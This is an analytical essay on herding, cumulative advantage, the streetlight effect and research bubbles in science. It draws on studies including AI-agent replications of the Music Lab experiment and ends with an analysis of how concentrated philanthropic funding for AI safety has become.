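Herding is hard to detect in real events, because each event happens only once and nobody can see what people would have chosen on their own. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running the same market several times. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. The download counts in each world started from zero.

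The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight social worlds than they did among the independent listeners, and a song's success varied more from one social world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew in a second experiment, when the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

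Salganik and colleagues say this resembles an information cascade but isn't identical to one. Participants didn't have to choose between two options, they could listen to a song before deciding, and there was no right answer beyond taste. The experiment shows that visible popularity makes outcomes more unequal and less predictable, but not that people rationally ignored their own opinions.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) then reversed the popularity ranking of the songs and showed the false ranking to participants in a study of 12,207 people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

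In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) adapted the Music Lab to research, with AI agents as the readers. A thousand agents, all running the same OpenAI model, read the titles and abstracts of the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent chose any number of papers to read in full. The agents worked one after another in ten communities of 100. In five communities, they saw how many earlier agents had picked each paper. In the other five, they did not see others' choices.

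| Outcome | Independent | Saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once across the five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Gini coefficient (0 is equal attention, and values near 1 mean a few papers get nearly all of it) | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that account for 80 per cent of choices in a community | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Choices were more concentrated in every community where agents saw earlier choices than in any community where they didn't. Agents who saw earlier choices also chose fewer papers, which could by itself leave more papers unread, so Chupilkin randomly discarded choices until every community had the same total, and the gap in concentration stayed the same.

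But herding mostly amplified tastes that the agents already shared. The overall ranking of papers in the social communities had a correlation of 0.953 with the ranking in the independent ones, where 1 would mean an identical order. The agents' tastes were unusually similar because every agent was a copy of the same model, and human economists would presumably disagree more to begin with. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. People with more varied tastes might be less swayed by the crowd, or chance might have more influence on which papers became popular.

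In a second experiment, Chupilkin tested the effect of chance directly. Twenty new communities of ten agents chose from twenty papers of middling appeal. Each paper had been chosen by between 10 and 70 per cent of the independent agents. In each community, a random half of the papers started with five fictitious selections and the other half with none. Agents chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had this head start and 14.45 per cent of the time when it did not, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 41.2 to 49.9). The difference was no smaller among the last five agents than among the first five.

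This is a very large effect for five meaningless votes, though the design probably made it larger. The first agent in a community saw ten papers with five selections each and 104 with none, a much starker contrast than readers of the real literature would see. An agent also risks nothing by adding a paper to an imaginary reading list, whereas a researcher who joins a direction commits years to it. Chupilkin also picked papers that were neither obvious favourites nor obvious failures. This makes the result consistent with both the near-identical rankings and the Music Lab, because popularity had the most influence in the middle, where quality left the outcome open. Most research directions that a newcomer has trouble choosing between are probably in the middle too.

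These agents were choosing what to read, and whether AI tools are narrowing what human scientists study is a separate question.

### What copying is good for

Copying has advantages, even in the cascade model. Carol is right 63 per cent of the time if she follows Ann and Bob, and 60 per cent if she relies on her pilot experiment. She can also skip the experiment, since she would ignore the result. If it would have taken three months, she saves that time and loses nothing. But the field loses information, because Bikhchandani and colleagues expect people to stop collecting it once a cascade starts, when collecting it takes time or money. The private signals that could have corrected the field would then never exist, so not even a survey could recover them.

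Copying can also bring together enough people to finish something difficult. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two directions, each of which needs at least 60 people to succeed. If everyone follows their own judgement and the field splits evenly, both directions fail. A cascade would put nearly everyone on one direction. It would pick the worse one 37 per cent of the time, but even that one might work.

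Where there is no such threshold, a field usually does better to spread out, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose 100 researchers would have a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem if they all worked on the likelier of two directions. If 30 of them moved to the other direction, they might have a 30 per cent chance of solving it there, while the chance of success on the first might fall only to 56 per cent because of diminishing returns. If the two directions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.44 × 0.70, or about 69 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake for all 100 to work on the better direction, even if they all agree which one it is.

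Kitcher's more surprising claim is that ambition can produce this spread when a pure love of truth would not. Researchers who each want only to use the best method will all choose the direction more likely to succeed. But with 100 people working on it, each has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting the credit. If a lone researcher on the other direction would have a 2 per cent chance of solving the problem, those who want credit will start to move there.

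Michael Strevens asked how well science's reward system does this in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Researchers therefore have less reason to pursue an unlikely direction than they would if every eventual success were rewarded, because a likelier direction will often get there first. Strevens argues that this is roughly what society should want, because discovering the same thing a second time adds little. The argument is less persuasive when a second, independent solution would be a valuable backup.

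But credit for originality doesn't reliably prevent herding. Banerjee considers a larger prize for the first person to choose the right option, and gives academia as the natural example. People with signals of their own then hold out against the crowd for longer, and a large enough prize could stop them from joining at all. But if the prize is only moderately larger, substantial herding remains, because people without signals still copy, and the crowd behind an option eventually grows so large that even people with contrary evidence join it. Kitcher also assumes that researchers know how likely each direction is to succeed. In a cascade their estimates are wrong, so ambition will spread them across directions based on those wrong estimates.

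In Kevin Zollman's models, researchers can settle on the worse of two methods even when they share all their evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), scientists choose repeatedly between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses whichever method currently seems better, and sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Once everyone stops using the new method, nobody learns anything more about it. If everyone sees all the results, an early run of unlucky ones can persuade the whole community to drop a new method that is actually better. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more often right, because the unlucky results don't reach everyone and somebody keeps testing the new method.

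In the cascade model, making private signals public completely solves the problem, because everyone receives a signal whatever they choose. But in much of research, only the people who work on a direction produce evidence about it. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives the example of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that doesn't show the bacterium responsible, and the idea revived only in the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found that bacterium. The 1954 result was already public and looked conclusive, so publishing it more widely would only have made things worse, but it would have helped if a few people had kept looking.

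The drawback of keeping a few dissenters is that they will usually be working on the worse option. Zollman's result is also not a general argument against communication. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that poorly connected communities have an advantage only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data from each study, and two nearly equal options. When experiments are large and one method is clearly better, a field can share everything and agree quickly with little risk.

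## How attention attracts more attention

A crowd can build up around a research direction even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose two directions are equally promising, and a funder with money for only one of them tosses a coin. The researchers in the winning direction hire two students, who build tools and publish six papers. Three years later, a newcomer compares the directions on results alone, ignoring how many people work on each, and picks the one with the tools and the papers. This choice is sensible because the newcomer will get more done there, but the difference between the directions began with the coin toss.

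This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which attention or money already received brings more of the same. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Attention can help a direction achieve more by bringing in money for tools, data and people, or it can help outsiders see more of the direction's value. This differs from an information cascade, in which people join a direction without making it any better. Hiding how many people work on each direction would prevent a cascade, but it would have made no difference to the newcomer in this example.

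### How far a head start carries

Suppose two equally good directions start with one researcher each. Larger directions have more jobs to offer, so each newcomer's chance of joining a direction equals its share of the researchers so far. By the time there are 100 researchers, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is a 40 per cent chance that one direction has at least 80 of them. If newcomers had chosen by tossing a coin instead, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

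Wei, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Do scientists trace hot topics?*, measured how strongly size attracts new work in physics. They took 315,082 papers that the Physical Review journals published between 1976 and 2009, and used the standard classification of physics to sort them into 5,472 fields. They then estimated the exponent α in

$$P(k)\propto k^{\alpha}$$

where k is the number of papers a field already has and P(k) is the relative chance that a new paper belongs to it. If α is 0, size makes no difference. If it is 1, as in the example above, a field with ten times as many papers gets ten times as many new ones. In physics it ranged from 0.52 to 0.87, depending on the year, so a field ten times as large got roughly three to seven times as many new papers.

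When the exponent is below 1, early leads shrink in relative terms. Suppose the exponent is 0.7, and one field has 100 papers and another has 10. If growth depended only on size, the smaller field would have about 380 papers by the time the larger one had 1,000, so the larger field's lead would have fallen from ten to one to less than three to one. Wei and colleagues also compared physics with other networks, most of which had higher exponents. For example, the exponent for links on the photo-sharing site Flickr was 1.0. They conclude that physicists follow hot topics, but less than people follow the crowd in most other settings.

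Even this may overstate how much size itself attracts people. Wei and colleagues define a hot field as one with many papers, but some fields are large because the classification defines them broadly or because they contain more good problems. So the exponent would be positive even if every physicist chose problems purely on merit.

### From one grant to the next

Winning one grant can help a researcher win the next. The grant pays for students and equipment, the students produce papers, the papers make the researcher better known, and reviewers then rate the next application more favorably. But a better researcher would win more grants anyway, so a string of successes doesn't show that the first grant caused the later ones.

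Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, separated the two by comparing applicants who narrowly won a €250,000 early-career grant with those who narrowly missed it. The main Dutch research funder ranked the applicants, all recent PhDs, and funded everyone above a strict cut-off. The lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers had almost the same scores.

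| Later outcome | Just above the cut-off | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. The gap between the best and worst applicants in the whole competition was about €450,000, so about 40 per cent of it arose at the cut-off, between people whom the reviewers could barely tell apart.

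Publication records don't seem to explain the gap, since the narrow winners did not publish more or gain more citations than the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because more of the losers stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about 15 per cent of them would have won a grant instead of 10 per cent, closing a little under a third of the gap. The rest may have arisen because reviewers respected the earlier grant, or because the winners had more time to write better proposals.

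The Dutch effect may be unusually large. In pooled data from 14 programmes in Europe and North America, about 20 per cent of applicants who narrowly won a grant won a later one, compared with 18 per cent of those who narrowly missed out, and most of the difference came from who applied again.

These figures describe people, and it isn't obvious how far they apply to research directions. In a direction with 200 researchers, lucky and unlucky near-ties should roughly cancel out. But in a direction with three researchers, one rejected application could prevent most future work. An observer who later finds that direction without money might assume that funders had judged it weak, when its application had missed the cut-off by a single rank.

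### Whether prizes cause growth or anticipate it

A prize draws attention to a topic on a known date, so prizes can be used to study how attention affects a whole topic. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected data on 405 prizes and their 2,900 awards between 1970 and 2007. They linked these to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown similarly over the ten years before the prize, based on six measures including papers, citations and new entrants.

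Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40 per cent more papers a year than the topics they were matched with, 33 per cent more citations and 37 per cent more new entrants. Almost half of these entrants were publishing for the first time.

The timing suggests that the prizes had some effect. Prizewinning topics and their matches had grown in parallel for a decade, and they began to diverge the year after the prize. But prize committees read the research and may recognise a breakthrough before it shows up in any count of papers, in which case the topic would have taken off anyway. Growth was greatest when the prize honoured recent work, which fits both explanations, since recent work is less well known and more likely to be about to take off. Jin and colleagues call their test non-causal. About 40 per cent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches.

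Money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues checked 2,853 of the topics that had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that NIH funding was about the same before and after the prize. Attention seems to have brought in people without more money, at least from the NIH.

A cleaner test looks at papers that winners published before their award, because an award can't improve a finished paper. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) did this for scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment in biomedicine. Citations to their earlier papers rose compared with those to similar papers by other scientists, but the boost was small and short-lived. *The HHMI Bump*, by the journalist Bob Grant, puts the boost at 12 per cent, based on more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators. It was larger for papers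 whose quality was uncertain, including those in new areas of research. Status probably has a larger effect in AI safety, where much of the work is new and experts often disagree about which proposals are good.

People already working near a prizewinner may not benefit. *Status Spillovers* finds that citation rates for articles closely related to the work of future Howard Hughes investigators fell substantially, on average, after the appointment. This is compatible with the growth of prizewinning topics if newcomers mostly cite the winner. Something similar seems to happen in large fields without any prize. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that new papers in large fields have trouble getting published, read and cited unless they refer to work that is already famous. Newcomers who join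 a large field because it gets a lot of attention may therefore receive very little themselves.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to see instead of where the answer is most likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. The effect depends on legibility, which is how easily an outsider can see that work is making progress.

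Easily measured progress can attract attention to a problem, much as money does. Suppose researchers can score their progress on one problem with a benchmark in an afternoon, but need two years to tell whether they are making progress on another. After a year, the first problem has a dozen results and the second has none. Students who need publications choose the first problem and build more benchmarks for it, which makes progress on it even easier to measure. The second problem looks hopeless, whether or not it is. Some critics say this has happened in alignment research.

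Choosing the project that the available information favours can be rational for each person and still bad for the group, even if the information is accurate. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which five people choose among five projects in each of two rounds. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. People who choose the same project all receive its full value, and after the first round everyone learns what the chosen projects are worth.

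Suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average, so a person who tries one gives up an average of 2.4 in the first round. There is a 20 per cent chance that the untried project turns out to be worth 15, which is 9 more than the known project, so the explorer can expect to gain 1.8 in the second round. That is less than 2.4, so nobody explores. But all five people would benefit from the discovery, so the group's expected gain is 9, almost four times what the explorer gives up.

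| What happens | Group's expected total | Chance that someone finds a project worth 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything, and each person tries a different project | 73 | 67% |
| Everyone knows of a project worth 6 and chooses it | 60 | 0% |
| Everyone knows of it, but four people try the other projects | 77 | 59% |

The group does best when it knows about the middling project and explores anyway. Knowing about the project harms the group only because each person would rather leave the exploring to others. This is different from a cascade because nobody has private evidence to ignore.

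In December 2024, Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this online with 180 participants, who played 720 rounds in groups of five. In each round, the players searched five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, typically worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds, the players could see one of the gems from the start. When that gem was a ruby, the share of hidden mountains that the group explored fell by 39 percentage points compared with rounds with no visible gem. The chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, fell by 56 per cent. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference.

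The group's earnings fell by only 5 per cent when its members saw a ruby, because rubies are fairly valuable and easy to collect. A research field in the same position would look productive, and someone measuring its average output would hardly notice the missing breakthroughs.

Competition reduced the effect. Seeing a ruby lowered exploration by about 20 percentage points when a mountain stopped paying out after three players had chosen it, but had no significant effect when only one player could profit from each mountain. This supports Kitcher's argument that competition for credit can spread researchers out. But later work on a topic usually receives substantial credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79 per cent as many citations as similar projects that came first.

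Researchers have also looked for the effect in the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982 a study linked Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. The link was moderately strong, so researchers kept studying that gene, and nobody found the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and identified the gene responsible in 1991, eight years before the Tangier gene, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

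Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. The promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. To test whether this was causal, Hoelzemann and colleagues used human genes that have counterparts in mice, which researchers tend to study first because it is cheaper, whether or not the genes matter for a disease. The result held up. One weakness is that their score for a gene's value depends partly on how many sources support it, so it partly measures attention. But genes with higher scores had more approved drugs, which suggests that the score also captures some real value.

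### Research bubbles

Attention that attracts more attention can also collapse. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) compare this to a market bubble, in which people pay more and more for an asset until they stop believing in it. They argue that who cites a piece of research can warn of a collapse, even when the number of citations looks healthy.

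Their diffusion index measures how far research spreads from the people and topics it started with. They placed millions of biomedical papers on two maps. On the social map, papers are close if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators. On the scientific map, papers are close if they cover similar medical subjects. The index is the average distance between a piece of research and the papers that cite it. A paper with 500 citations, all from its authors' collaborators, will score low on the social map.

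Kang and colleagues illustrate the index with two papers. A 2002 paper from the cardiologist Piero Anversa's group reported that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it after a heart attack. It received more than half of its 887 citations within five years, but the citations did not spread to more distant groups and subfields over time. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 of the group's papers over falsified or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy, by a team that included the future Nobel laureate Tasuku Honjo, received only 12 per cent of its 2,469 citations in the first five years, and more distant groups and subfields came to cite it over time.

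Kang and colleagues chose these cases knowing how they ended, so their larger test is more convincing. They traced 28,504 biomedical subfields and defined a collapse as a two-year fall in citations in the lowest 0.5 per cent of all two-year changes, after allowing for each subfield's normal ups and downs. About 16 per cent of the subfields collapsed. Among those in the lowest tenth for social diffusion, 22.5 per cent had collapsed by the age of 20, compared with 9.1 per cent in the highest tenth. Social diffusion predicted collapse better than scientific diffusion did, perhaps because a close-knit group shares methods and assumptions that outsiders don't.

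Kang and colleagues think researchers could see a collapse coming years ahead, but the statistical models use the index from the year before the collapse, so these figures directly support only a year's warning. The index is also a weak guide to any single direction, because more than three-quarters of the least diffused subfields had not collapsed by age 20. A sudden drop in citations can also mean researchers solved the problem or found a better method. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that risky new work may need a small, tight group at the start, so low diffusion is more worrying in a large direction than in one with three people.

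Technical language can also keep diffusion low. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that new ideas have spread much less beyond their home fields over the past four decades, and that work with more technical terminology spreads least. Kang and colleagues control for the general decline by comparing subfields of the same age in the same year. But a mathematical research direction could still score low on diffusion because few outsiders can read it.

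Funding reacts more slowly than citations. New grants in the collapsed subfields peaked about seven years before the collapse, but papers in more than 80 per cent of these subfields still acknowledged new grants afterwards. Some of that money may have paid for good work, since an unpopular subfield can still have useful questions left. But a newcomer who judges a direction by its grants may be relying on opinions that are several years old. The timing of entry also seems to matter. Scientists who were publishing in a subfield around the time it collapsed produced fewer papers over the next ten years than those who had been there earlier, although late entrants may differ in other ways.

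### AI tools and the range of research

AI tools could strengthen the streetlight effect, because they work best where there is already plenty of data. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers that had used AI methods among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations.

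Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues mapped the papers by content and found that random batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were following up the same popular result without building on each other's work. AI was more common in topics with more data available, but its use had almost no relation to funders' priorities or the topics' earlier impact.

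The comparison is between papers that used AI, which make up only 0.75 per cent of the total, and papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers 4.63 per cent less ground. It also doesn't show that AI caused the narrowing, since the same data-rich topics might have attracted many researchers anyway. Individual scientists who used AI still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but ambitious people may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause. Most of their evidence concerns older methods, and they describe their results on language models as preliminary.

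In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI research agents sets of five related papers and asked for novel ideas. The agents, built from five designs and five language models, produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Within an area, the ideas were 7.5 per cent less spread out than the human papers, despite the request for novelty. The ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were. About 90 per cent of the ideas included a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5 per cent addressed a new question.

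Tang and Yang controlled what the agents read and were asked to do, so their experiment is good evidence about what these systems produce. It is weaker evidence about how using them affects science, because no scientist chose among the ideas or carried them out. The comparison with later human papers is also somewhat unfair to the agents, since the people who wrote those papers had not set out to extend five particular articles. Four of the models were small, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is no longer the company's strongest. But a bigger model may not help by itself, because GPT-5.4's ideas were less spread out than any other model's.

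Tang and Yang also treat it as a weakness that the agents' ideas included fewer of the keywords that became popular the following year, 28.5 per cent compared with 36.5 per cent for human papers. This partly conflicts with Tang and Yang's concern about narrowness, because an agent that explored neglected questions would miss the popular keywords too. The finding that the ideas stayed close to the starting papers is more useful for someone choosing a direction. If most people give these tools the best-known papers in a field, the tools will mostly suggest more work on popular questions. An agent given five papers in a neglected direction would presumably stay close to those instead.

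## When a few funders decide

It takes thousands of researchers to make a topic highly cited, but a handful of people may decide where its money goes. Suppose a newcomer finds ten groups with grants to work on the same research direction. If one grantmaker approved all ten grants, they reflect one decision that the direction deserves money, not ten. The groups presumably believe in their work too, but the newcomer can't see the groups that asked the same grantmaker to fund something else and were turned down.

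Suppose a research direction is as likely to be good as not. If ten people who are each right 60 per cent of the time independently favour it, and nobody opposes it, the odds that it is good rise to about 58 to 1. If ten grants all follow the opinion of one person who is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds rise to only 4 to 1.

### Proposals written to suit the funder

Applicants can distort the signal further by proposing what they think the funder wants. Suppose 40 groups apply to the only funder in a field, and 20 want to work on direction A and 20 on direction B. The funder prefers A and gives all its money to A. If ten of the groups that wanted B then rewrite their proposals to fit A, 30 of the 40 groups now say they work on A. The funder may take this majority as confirmation that A is the better direction, although its own decision produced it.

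It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody sees the proposal an applicant would have written for a different funder. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

Scientists can easily reword a proposal, but getting them to change what they work on is expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how biomedical researchers responded when the NIH set money aside for particular topics. The NIH typically offered $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic (LSE, *Scientist led or mission oriented*, 2019). Scientists mostly pursued topics close to their existing work. According to an American Economic Association summary, this similarity mattered much more than the amount of money on offer.

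A 2018 draft by Myers, with its abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates the cost of changing a scientist's direction. A shift of one standard deviation, which Myers calls qualitatively small, takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of about $330,000. But Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

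A funder who announces a topic will mostly attract people whose work was already close to it, and some of them may only be describing their old work in new words. AI safety is probably easier to steer than biomedicine, because many of its applicants are new to the field and have no established topic to leave.

### How concentrated AI safety funding is

Funder concentration is the degree to which a few decision-makers control a field's money. Manifund, which runs a grantmaking platform, publishes a bulletin that lists 13 funders of AI safety. The table below uses its figures from November 2026.

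| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
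| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of funder $i$. The index is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. If one funder gives everything, it is 1, and if ten funders give equal amounts, it is 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index therefore gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. For 2025,

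$$H\approx 0.722^2+0.106^2+0.062^2+0.053^2+\dots\approx 0.54$$

which is equivalent to about 1.9 equal funders. Coefficient Giving's share contributes 0.52 of the 0.54, so the other funders hardly affect the result. For 2026 the index falls to 0.33, or about three equal funders. For comparison, the merger guidelines that American competition authorities issued in 2023 treat any market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

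Funding is becoming less concentrated even though Coefficient Giving is growing quickly. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2026 total was on track to pass $1 billion, including $352 million committed in August alone. But everyone else's giving is expected to grow faster, from $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026.

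Some of that $852 million may never be given. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and the forecasts for the largest newcomers are among the least certain. For example, Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gives only the $130 million it was finalising in June, and Astralis stops at the $60 million it had raised by August. Suppose too that Longview and Macroscopic each give half of what the table shows. The field would then have the equivalent of only 2.3 equal funders.

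The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year, $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and AISTOF gives some of its money through Manifund. The table misses other money because Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out some very large grants.

The table's biggest omission is spending by companies and governments, including AI companies' own safety teams, the UK's Alignment Project, and Nvidia's promise of $250 million in computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The index therefore describes the choices open to a researcher who depends on philanthropy, but not those open to someone employed by Anthropic or a government institute.

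It also describes large directions better than small ones. A direction with three researchers needs only one interested funder, and a funder with $4 million a year could easily support it. The number of funders willing to consider such a direction matters more than their shares of the total. But a direction will have trouble growing to 200 people without funding from Coefficient Giving.

### Shared donors and shared judges

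Many of these funders depend on the same donors. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. SFF relied for years on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026. According to Manifund, Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. He also backs Lightcone Commons, whose launch post in July 2026 listed about $5 million from him and $10 million from Tallinn for the first round.

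If we treat all of Coefficient Giving's money as Moskovitz's and add his share of the other two funds, the equivalent number of funders in 2026 drops only from 3.0 to 2.9. The overlap matters more to the small funds. If Moskovitz lost interest in AI safety, SFF would lose almost half the money in its main round at the same time as Coefficient Giving lost its main donor.

Funds with the same donors can still differ in their judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators don't work for Coefficient Giving, and some of them like very different projects. The fund's records show that Tallinn was once the largest donor to two simultaneous grant rounds with different evaluators. Different donors can also rely on the same evaluators. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes.

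Some judges also work for more than one fund. Lightcone Commons has confirmed 15 evaluators, and at least six of them have also evaluated or approved grants for SFF. Another two run or advise the Transformative AI Fund, one of the smaller funders in the table. Two grants from different funds may therefore reflect the same person's opinion.

However, counting Coefficient Giving as a single judge is too harsh. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 75 Coefficient Giving staff work on AI, and Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If its budget were split equally among five fully independent teams, the whole field would have the equivalent of about ten equal funders in 2026 instead of three. But its teams share a strategy and a main donor, so the effective number is somewhere between three and ten.

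Faster approvals may increase the variety of grants, because fewer colleagues can block an unusual one. But fewer people also check each decision, and some of the grants are very large. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is two and a half times as large as SFF's main round.

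A much larger group of donors may soon arrive. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, a post about Manifund's essay prize, quotes an estimate that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged shares worth about $37.8 billion. Other employees have pledged shares possibly worth billions more, and Anthropic has promised to match those pledges. The value of the pledged shares depends on Anthropic's share price, and the donors may choose other causes.

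Suppose the co-founders gave 5 per cent of the $37.8 billion to AI safety in a year. That would be about $1.9 billion, slightly more than the 2026 total in the table. The field would then have the equivalent of 8.5 equal funders if each of the seven chose independently, but about three, as it does now, if they all followed the same adviser. The co-founders also share an employer and, presumably, some views about which safety research matters, so even separate decisions might be less independent than they look.

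### What a large funder can do, and what its mistakes cost

A large funder can pay for exploration that no individual researcher would choose. In the earlier example of the five projects, nobody tried an unknown one, because most of the benefit would have gone to the other four people. A funder who pays for all five and cares about their total output has a strong reason to send someone to explore. A large funder can also see most of the applications in a field, avoid paying twice for the same work, and move money into gaps, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do with Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new organisations.

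Coefficient Giving's early grants are evidence that this can work. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, whose first full programme had five trainees. In a letter about Coefficient Giving's achievements, its CEO says MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this success for the letter, and we don't know how many similar grants failed. Still, few other philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI risk when Coefficient Giving started, so without a dominant funder the field might have had less money.

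When a large funder makes a mistake, few others can correct it. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), written under its old name, that it was slow to act on its view that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive. It then raised its spending on this work from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. AISTOF, a fund that a former portfolio manager founded in 2023, was already paying for some of this research, but it gave only about $15 million in 2025, too little to make up for most of the delay.

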